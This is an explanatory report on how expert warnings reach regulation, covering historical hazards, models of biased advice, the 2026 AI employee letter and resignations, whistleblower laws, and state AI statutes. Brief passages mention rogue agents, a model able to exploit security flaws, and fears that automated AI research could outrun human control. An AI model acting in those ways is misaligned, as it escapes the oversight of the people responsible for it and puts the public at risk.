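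The EU has begun to loosen its rules for gene-edited plants, which breeders create by making small changes to a plant's own DNA. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that such plants fall under the GM rules. The Commission proposed an exemption in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed on a law in December 2025. Plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most GM requirements, though seed packets must still carry a label. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides do not qualify. More than 30 Nobel laureates had urged the Parliament to support the reform, which was also backed by European seed breeders and farmers' groups that hoped for crops better suited to drought. Scientists' views on safety had changed much less than the organised interests had.

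### Comparing the five cases

| | Ozone | Climate | Leaded petrol | Recombinant DNA | GM crops in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What most experts agreed on | CFCs threaten ozone (by 1986) | People are warming the planet (by about 2001) | Exhaust lead harms the public (by the 1980s) | Some experiments might be dangerous (1974) | Approved crops are as safe to eat as others (by 2010) |
| Who would pay for limits | A few chemical makers and their customers | Fossil fuel producers and most energy users | Additive makers and refiners | The researchers | Seed companies and some farmers |
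| Substitute | In development | Only partial for decades | Available, but less profitable | Safer laboratory methods | Conventional crops |
| Visible harm | Ozone hole | Extreme weather, hard to attribute | Workers in 1924; little in the public | None | None from the crops |
| Main employers of the experts | Universities and government agencies | Universities and government agencies | Industry, until the 1960s | Universities | Universities, public agencies and companies |
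| Time to a binding rule | 4 years to the US aerosol ban, 13 to the treaty | 31 years from the 1979 report to US vehicle limits, since repealed | Nearly 50 years to the first lasting US limits | 2 years, for funded laboratories | Rules came before the crops |

No factor in the table separates the quick cases from the slow ones. Limits on leaded petrol took half a century despite visible victims at the start, while limits on recombinant DNA took two years without any. Concentrated costs don't explain the difference in speed either, since a few firms stood to lose from limits on both CFCs and lead. Both cases are entrepreneurial politics in James Q. Wilson's scheme. The largest difference between them may be that universities and NASA studied ozone independently, whereas the lead industry controlled most of the research on its own product.

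The availability of substitutes looks like the best explanation for why some warnings became law, but governments can help to create those substitutes. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives to CFCs made regulation easier long before the treaty. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, likewise challenges the view that rules drive technology from the top down, and treats companies' technological power as central. Sunstein, however, notes that American firms began to look for alternatives when they faced public concern and regulation. These accounts are compatible, because the 1978 ban encouraged research that later made the 1987 treaty cheaper. A government that waits for a substitute before acting may therefore never get one, because companies might develop it only under the threat of regulation.

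### Warnings that turned out to be wrong

These five cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Historians write about warnings that proved right or started a long fight, and have little to write about when a warning was wrong and everyone ignored it. Well-known cases therefore tend to make experts look more reliable than they are, and governments more foolish for ignoring them.

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to correct for this by looking for rules that governments had adopted against risks that weren't real. They collected 88 alleged examples, mostly from authors who complain of over-regulation. To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two tests: a regulator had acted on the suspected risk, and scientists later had high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that it did not exist. Counting the verdicts in their list gives these totals:

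| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | GM organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would create other risks | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review shows that many favourite examples of over-regulation are bad ones, including ozone depletion and global warming, which it classes as real risks. But the 88 cases are examples that critics chose, not a random sample of rules, so finding four false alarms among them doesn't show how often governments regulate harmless things.

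The result also depends on how the undecided cases are resolved. If all 32 proved to be false alarms that regulators had acted on, the total would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the list. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently. GM organisms are an obvious candidate for reclassification, given what the European Commission and the US National Academies concluded about them.

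Swine flu is the most useful of the four false alarms because the experts were unanimous. In January 1976, a new flu strain infected a group of soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–1919. In March, President Gerald Ford met the country's leading flu specialists, who all voted to vaccinate the whole population. About four months after the outbreak, Congress approved $135 million with little debate.

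The epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million of some 200 million Americans had been vaccinated, because a rare nerve disease was appearing more often in vaccinated people. Vaccination probably caused some deaths, and the government later paid $83 million to people who sued.

The experts had been less united than the vote suggested. One government adviser had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the advisory committee never properly discussed this. Many scientists at the president's meeting felt that he had already made up his mind. Hansen and Tickner still doubt that the decision was clearly wrong at the time, since a real epidemic could have killed very many people. This is another reason not to judge experts or governments only by the outcome, since a warning can be reasonable even if the disaster never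 happens.

A fairer study would start with warnings instead of famous results. Researchers could, for example, take every hazard that national academies reported in 1985, record how strongly experts agreed and who would have to pay, and then follow each one for 40 years. Few people would probably remember most of those hazards.

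## Does it matter whether the experts work in companies, universities or government?

For about four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on leaded petrol, and they seemed to agree that the fuel was safe. Experts' employers affect what they can see, what they may say in public, and who gains if officials believe them. This matters a great deal for AI, because most of the people who know the newest models well work for the companies that build them. University researchers can speak more freely but see less, and government testers mostly see what companies choose to show them.

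### What a biased adviser can get across

Officials often depend on advisers who want somewhat different policies than they do. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled how much such an adviser can tell them. In their model, the adviser knows something the official doesn't, such as how dangerous a technology is, and can exaggerate without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. The official knows which way the adviser leans.

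Suppose a risk's true level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a minister wants the strictness of the rules to match it. An adviser knows the level but wants rules 10 points stricter. If the minister believed exact numbers, the adviser would report 60 when the truth was 50. A minister who expected this would subtract 10, but then the adviser would have a reason to add more, and the minister would soon learn nothing from exact numbers.

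The adviser can still honestly say whether the level is below or above 30. If the adviser says "below", the minister sets strictness at 15, the middle of that range, and if the adviser says "above", the minister sets it at 65. If the level is exactly 30, the adviser wants strictness at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The adviser prefers 15 if the level is any lower and 65 if it is any higher, so telling the truth is the adviser's best choice. But the minister can't tell whether the level is, for example, 35 or 95.

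If the adviser wants rules only 5 points stricter, the adviser can send three honest messages, with dividing lines at about 13 and 47. If the gap is 25 points or more, the adviser can't convey anything. Crawford and Sobel proved that advice takes the form of broad ranges under fairly general assumptions, and that it becomes more informative as the two sides' aims get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

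The direction of the bias matters too. If a company's adviser wants rules 10 points weaker, the dividing line moves to 70. The minister then learns quite a lot from "above 70" but less from "below 70", which covers most of the scale. An official should therefore learn more from a company that admits a serious danger than from one that says the danger is modest. Campaigners who want strict rules should be more informative when they say the danger is modest.

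*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. In the model, hearing the second expert is always worthwhile if the two are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction. Letting experts with opposite biases rebut each other can bring out the whole truth. The model assumes that both experts know the same facts, whereas a second AI company may have run a test that the first did not. Still, a senator would probably learn more from one executive and one critic than from two executives who want the same law.

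Officials can also ask for evidence they can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations where people can withhold information but can't lie about it. A regulator who can verify a company's test results can assume the worst about any test the company leaves out, which gives the company a reason to disclose all but its worst results. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) combines the two by letting experts talk freely and also send messages that are costly to falsify.

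### What agreement and sacrifice are worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a hazard is real, which is odds of one to four. Ten experts, each right 70% of the time, all say that it is. Each expert is 70/30, or about 2.3, times as likely to warn of a hazard that is real as of one that isn't, so each independent warning multiplies the odds by 2.3. Ten independent warnings raise the probability above 99%. But if all ten experts rely on the same laboratory test, their warnings count as one, and the probability rises to about 37%.

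The speaker's interests also affect how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose company employees who would lose money by speaking out warn of a hazard 30% of the time if it is real and 3% of the time if it isn't. Their warning multiplies the odds that the hazard is real by ten. A consultancy that sells safety tests might warn 80% of the time if the hazard is real and 50% of the time if it isn't, so its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

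| What the official hears | Probability that the hazard is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| Ten experts with independent evidence, all agreeing | Above 99% |
| Ten experts who share three sources, all agreeing | 76% |
| Ten experts who share one source, all agreeing | 37% |
| One warning against the speaker's interest | 71% |
| One warning that serves the speaker's interest | 29% |

Silence can also be evidence. If the employees say nothing, the probability falls only to about 15%, because they would probably have kept quiet anyway. If the consultancy says nothing, the probability falls to about 9%. Officials should therefore not be much reassured by the silence of people who would suffer for speaking up.

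### Where AI experts work

In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies and about 41% to universities, according to Stanford University's AI Index. By 2022, about 71% went to companies, 20% to universities and hardly any to government.

Companies also own most of the computing power used for AI. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the private sector's share of computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked had risen from about 40% in 2019 to 80%. Britain's Isambard-AI, which public researchers use, has about 5,400 AI chips, while Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had about 200,000 in early 2025. University teams can study models that companies have released, but they can't train comparable ones to see how a danger develops.

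Unreleased models are the hardest for outside experts to study. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Outside experts could have predicted this ability, but they could not have tested for it without access to the model.

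| Who | What they know | What they may disclose | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Unreleased models and internal test results | What the employer allows | Pay, shares, and rules that hurt rivals more |
| Former company staff | The same, but increasingly out of date | What their exit agreements allow | Attention, or a new career in advocacy |
| University researchers | Published work and released models | Nearly everything | Grants, reputation and sometimes company funding |
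| Non-profit researchers | Public evidence and what insiders tell them | Most of it, unless they signed a confidentiality agreement | Donations and influence |
| Government testers | Models that companies share, and sometimes secret intelligence | What ministers and companies agree to | A bigger budget, or a later job at a company |

None of these groups is free of bias. Academics don't usually own shares in an AI company, but an academic who wants to look clever has a reason to repeat what colleagues already believe. Experts who confer before advising an official may be better at working out which of two answers is more likely, but they can also accidentally hide how many of them were unsure at the start.

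Hearings give a rough idea of whom legislators listen to. The witnesses at a US Senate hearing in May 2023 were Sam Altman of OpenAI, an executive from IBM and Gary Marcus, a critic from academia. Two months later the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two professors, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Half of the six witnesses worked for companies, but two hearings are far too few to establish a pattern.

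The New York City Council held a much larger hearing in October 2026, with 14 panels and dozens of speakers. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* names seven witnesses from the AI field, four who worked for AI companies and three who used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people only after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. Legislators can summon a company but usually have to question whomever it sends. Three of the four company witnesses worked on policy, and only Anthropic's ran a team that tests models. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that when the council speaker asked the companies to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI's head of policy development said she didn't know, and added that even a 1% chance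 would be unacceptable.

### What governments can find out for themselves

The US Congress used to employ its own technology experts. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and put it under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The office had about 140 permanent staff, brought in outside specialists for each study and published around 750 reports on subjects such as acid rain and missile defence. It normally set out the options and left the choice to Congress.

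Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and cut off the office's funding the following year, as part of a wider effort to reduce spending on Congress itself. The office had cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the same work. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since expanded its own technology assessments.

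Members without such help must decide whether to spend their own staff's time on AI. One senior House Democrat said spending it would be "a waste" if a special committee could learn the subject instead (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November elections, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the special committee to protect their own jurisdiction.

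Britain has gone furthest in hiring AI experts for a government body. It set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By then the institute had more than 100 technical staff, including people from the leading companies, such as Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The staff test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons and whether their safeguards work, sometimes before release. But no British law requires companies to hand over their models or lets the institute block a model.

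The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also began in 2023 as an AI safety institute, inside the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress allotted it up to $10 million for 2024, a fraction of the British budget. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models, and it examined OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute before its release. The Trump administration gave the centre its present name in June 2025 and directed it towards national security risks and foreign AI systems. Like the British institute, it started with no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. But the government may have more influence than its formal powers suggest. According to Axios, the Trump administration has been an "industry gatekeeper" since the Mythos disclosure.

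A government tester can run the same test on rival companies' models and compare the results with secret intelligence about attackers, which no company can do alone. In the example above, this would give the official new evidence rather than another opinion on the same evidence. But a tester that relies on companies for voluntary access has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. A legal right to test models would weaken that reason, although testers would still need company engineers to explain what they were looking at.

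### More than 1,100 employees sign a letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems, and thezvi quotes much of it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Decoder points out that they want the ability to slow down and do not ask for a pause.

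The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A saved copy of the list shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total had reached 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

Signing was probably a small risk for most of these people. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and the company published its own endorsement, so an OpenAI engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders. The 267 people who signed anonymously took even less of a risk, although some may have stayed anonymous because they feared trouble at work. Signing would have been much riskier at a company whose leaders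 opposed the letter, and therefore stronger evidence of what the signers believed.

The request was also safe for the companies, because an international arrangement would slow their rivals too. If it kept everyone in the same relative position, it might benefit whoever was ahead.

The 1,134 signatures represent fewer than 1,134 independent judgments, because nearly half came from one company, whose staff talk to each other and see many of the same internal results. The list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, who may know no more about automated research than an outsider. But the four largest groups of signatories work for competitors that keep their unreleased models secret from each other. If we treat each of these four companies as an independent source, the probability in the earlier example would rise from 20% to about 88%, compared with 37% for a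 single source.

The signatories' comments show that they did not have to agree on much to sign. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, while an OpenAI researcher feared every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. A Google scientist warned that a badly designed attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good. One OpenAI signatory said he firmly opposed regulatory capture, and another signatory complained that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands.

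John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a different reason for signing. He said the letter helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows what the others think and knows that the others know it too. A letter can do this even if the signers give up little by signing. If people at each company would accept a slowdown as long as the others did, learning that their rivals feel the same way might be enough to start talks.

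Axios describes the AI companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, each company would gain by racing ahead while the others slowed down, so knowing that the others were willing to stop would not be enough. Companies would need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating, which is presumably why the signatories turned to the government. But in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to work together to pace development themselves, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

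### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September, six weeks after the letter, one of its signatories gave up his job at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. When he resigned, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". His post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

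Coxon told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had nothing left to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Axios presumes that other researchers who had resigned over safety had worked long enough to keep their shares. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, which meant giving up a well-paid career.

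He did keep shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But Coxon attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic and called for a slowdown that would probably lower the value of each, so if anything his shares made his warning more costly to him, even though damage to Anthropic might help OpenAI. He also became famous, which some people would value more than the money, and we have no way to measure that.

Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with non-profits that warn about AI and give money to liberal causes, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision to resign was his own. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work. He also met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs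 the non-profit AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo told him that leaving was the right decision. Their conversation means that the two men's warnings are not entirely independent, though it doesn't make Coxon's resignation insincere.

Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone. He made few claims that an outsider could check. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they are under, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that it would.

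Some of Coxon's colleagues confirmed his most checkable claim, which was about what they believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also thought the risk from present models was low, NDTV reports. Dramatic resignations are fairly common in AI, but this time current employees publicly backed the person who left (Fortune, 2026). Their support may help explain the attention Coxon received, which *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses. We can't separate the effect of that support from that of the lost shares or the Hugging Face attack earlier in the summer.

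Officials should also consider how many people could have resigned. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers. If the danger is real, three in every 1,000 will quit with a public warning, and if it isn't, only three in every 10,000 will. Any given researcher is then ten times as likely to resign if the danger is real, the same ratio as for the costly warning in the earlier example. But with 5,000 researchers, at least one resignation is almost certain if the danger is real and 78% likely if it isn't. An official who learns only that somebody resigned should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 20% to about 24%. Knowing the number of resignations would help much more, because we would expect about 15 if the danger is real and one or two if it isn't.

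The effect of a warning also depends on what the listener already believes. The senior House Democrat who spoke to Solender thought Coxon was wrong, and said people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. An official who gives a prediction a 1% chance of being true, then hears a warning that multiplies the odds by ten, should raise that estimate to only about 9%. Two reasonable officials who start with different estimates can therefore still disagree widely after hearing the same costly signal.

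### Are the warnings advertising?

Some people suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. Coxon anticipated this and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If they were using fear to sell products, we might expect them to sound more alarmed in public. But outsiders mostly have to take his word for what executives say in private, and a company could benefit from a frightening reputation without anyone having planned it.

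A company's actions are better evidence of how seriously it takes a risk than its statements are. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its training, which is expensive and so unlikely to be done just for publicity. On the other hand, employees who warn of extinction but stay at an AI company keep their salaries and shares. They may sincerely think that their company is safer than the one that would replace it, but outsiders can't easily distinguish this from wanting to keep a good job.

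A second suspicion is that established companies want rules that keep out competitors, which is one route to regulatory capture. Some of Anthropic's positions fit its commercial interests. Willison notes that it did not sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, though Anthropic said that it had never advocated a ban on them. In Anthropic's own statement, Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a better one. He cited cyberattacks and biological weapons, and those risks may be real, but a crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations.

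Others see party politics behind the warnings. Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports President Trump's AI agenda, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the calls for regulation were "naked political activism". His group has a stake in the outcome too. Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that a legislator should welcome such conflict, since advisers who want opposite things can expose each other's exaggerations. But this works only if both sides know the facts, and the companies' critics usually can't see the unreleased models.

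### Protecting people who warn

Kokotajlo had faced a more direct financial threat than Coxon did. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested shares. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements were too broad and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help them, because it protects people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

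Employees still have reason to be careful. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. At the New York hearing, the company's witness said she was not involved in that decision and that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation. Outsiders can rarely establish why a company fired someone, but colleagues who hear of such cases may decide to keep quiet.

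California's 2025 law on frontier AI closes part of the gap by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It would probably not have protected a pretraining researcher who stayed in his job and posted a warning on social media.

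A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and contractors. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect people who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November.

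Legal protection makes speaking out less risky, which also makes a warning weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose a new law raises the chance that an employee gives a warning from 30% to 60% if the hazard is real, and from 3% to 10% if it isn't. An official who initially thought a hazard was 20% likely would then raise that estimate to 60% after a warning, compared with 71% without the law. But the official would be twice as likely to hear about a real hazard, and silence would be somewhat more reassuring. The law therefore seems worthwhile, unless officials have so little time that a few more false alarms would make them stop listening.

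The New York City Council is considering a stronger incentive, which would give whistleblowers a share of any fines the city recovers from AI companies whose violations they report. Someone who stands to collect part of a fine is no longer speaking against their own interest, so officials should give their word less weight. The proposal avoids much of this problem because nobody gets paid until the city has recovered a penalty, which should discourage baseless claims. It would reward employees who bring documents or test results that investigators can verify, but it wouldn't help someone like Coxon, who mainly fears something no company has done yet.

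## Why did some US states and the European Union pass laws on frontier AI?

California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, after their governors blocked or weakened stricter bills. Both laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's rules are stricter, partly because the EU was already writing a general law on AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Experts influenced all these laws, but they disagreed publicly about how strict the rules should be, so politicians could choose which experts to follow.

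California offers the best comparison because state senator Scott Wiener wrote two frontier AI bills a year apart, and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first and signed the second.

### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) adds that the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could also have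 held developers liable for harm.

The bill divided experts. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. Yann LeCun and two Stanford computer scientists, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, opposed it, and Li argued that it would hurt academic research and open-source software. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI opposed the bill even though its CEO, Sam Altman, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

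In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, and that it was not based on evidence about where AI was heading.

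Experts disagreed about the bill, so Newsom did not override a consensus when he vetoed it. It is less clear whether he acted mainly for the reasons he gave. The industry had lobbied hard for a veto, and he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

### What the working group recommended

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three scholars to advise him on what to do instead. They were Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had campaigned against SB 1047, but the reviewers of the group's draft included Bengio, who had supported it, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that estimates of extinction risk can guide policy. The group also received more than 60 comments, mostly from academia, business and civil society.

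The final report came out in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, took no position on any bill. They acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, and did not try to settle the question. Instead, they favoured rules that would produce better evidence:

- **Publication.** Companies should disclose how they assess and reduce risks, protect their models from theft and test them before release. An index of major developers had given them an average score of just 31% for openness about their safeguards.
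- **Outside checks.** Independent researchers should be able to test models without the threat of a ban or a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such a "safe harbor" in 2024.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law could protect employees who report serious risks even if the company has broken no law.
- **Incident reports.** Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
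- **Thresholds.** Legislators should not decide which companies to cover by computing power alone, and should make the criteria easy to change.

The case for outside checks drew partly on the example of the oil company ExxonMobil, whose own scientists had projected global warming fairly accurately while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

Rules like these are fairly cheap, and people can support them without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

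### How much of the advice entered SB 53

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, began as a plan to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May 2025, before Wiener added safety rules in July, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for those rules. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the working group's report may have given him the go-ahead to add them.

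The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then proposed amendments to bring the bill closer to the report. Legislators removed or weakened several of the bill's provisions before passing it in September.

| Working group's advice | The bill with the committee's July amendments | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety practices and test results | Included | Included |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audits from 2030 | No compulsory audits |
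| Safe harbor for independent researchers | Not included | Not included |
| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Mainly staff who assess or manage safety risks |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers, open to the public | The same |
| Thresholds that are easy to change | The attorney general could change them by regulation | A state department recommends changes each year |

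The main duties in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

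The revenue threshold fits neither Newsom's objection to SB 1047 nor the experts' advice. Bommasani and colleagues warned against using ordinary measures of company size because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential models. The July amendments set the threshold at $100 million, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A company with $400 million in revenue can therefore train a model as powerful as its larger rivals' but have much lighter duties.

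SB 53 attracted less opposition than SB 1047. Supporters included the University of California, the state's labour federation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group founded by Stuart Russell. Few prominent academics campaigned against it. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations opposed it, but no leading AI developer appears by name on the official list of opponents. Anthropic endorsed the bill about three weeks before Newsom signed it.

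Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, credited the working group with providing a "roadmap" for regulation. He also pointed to the lack of national standards and asked legislators to align the law with any standards Congress later adopted.

### Did the experts change the law or provide cover?

The working group clearly influenced the bill. The Assembly committee named the group's report as the source of several amendments, and some passages closely follow its recommendations. But the bill mostly kept the recommendations that burdened companies least. Even its supporters argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what large developers already did voluntarily.

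Li, Chayes and Cuéllar summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) that the law moves "towards" those principles. "Towards" is a careful choice, because the law mostly relies on companies to describe their own safety work and does little to verify it.

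Newsom's change of mind on thresholds is the best clue to how the report helped him. In 2024 he objected that a bill covered only the largest models, but in 2025 he signed one with an even narrower scope. The working group may have persuaded him that computing power is an acceptable first filter. More likely, the threshold had never been his main objection, and he accepted SB 53 because it had no ban on releases, no mandatory audits and far less legal risk for developers. He could then cite the report to say that he was following the evidence rather than reversing himself.

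The evidence had also changed between the two bills. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and a warning from OpenAI that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. These findings could have made Newsom more willing to sign a law, regardless of who was advising him.

Political cover can still be useful. California enacted its first frontier AI law three months after the report. If the working group had insisted on audits and liability, Newsom might have vetoed a second bill. We can't know whether he would have signed a version with the 2030 audits, because legislators never sent him one.

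### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path, except that the governor had the bill weakened instead of vetoing it and waiting for another. Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, which they did in early 2026.

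| | As passed | As signed, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developers may not release them | No ban |
| Main test of which companies are covered | Spending on computing power | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
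| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator |

Hochul presented New York's law as building on California's, and most of her changes brought it closer to SB 53. California's working group therefore indirectly influenced New York's law. The New York law is stricter in some ways, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a specialised office to oversee developers. The law's main requirements take effect in January 2027.

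An earlier draft of the RAISE Act required yearly outside audits, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois became the exception in July 2026, when it enacted SB 315, a frontier AI law that requires annual independent audits. No leading developer of frontier models has its headquarters in Illinois, so its legislators had less reason than California's to worry about driving one away.

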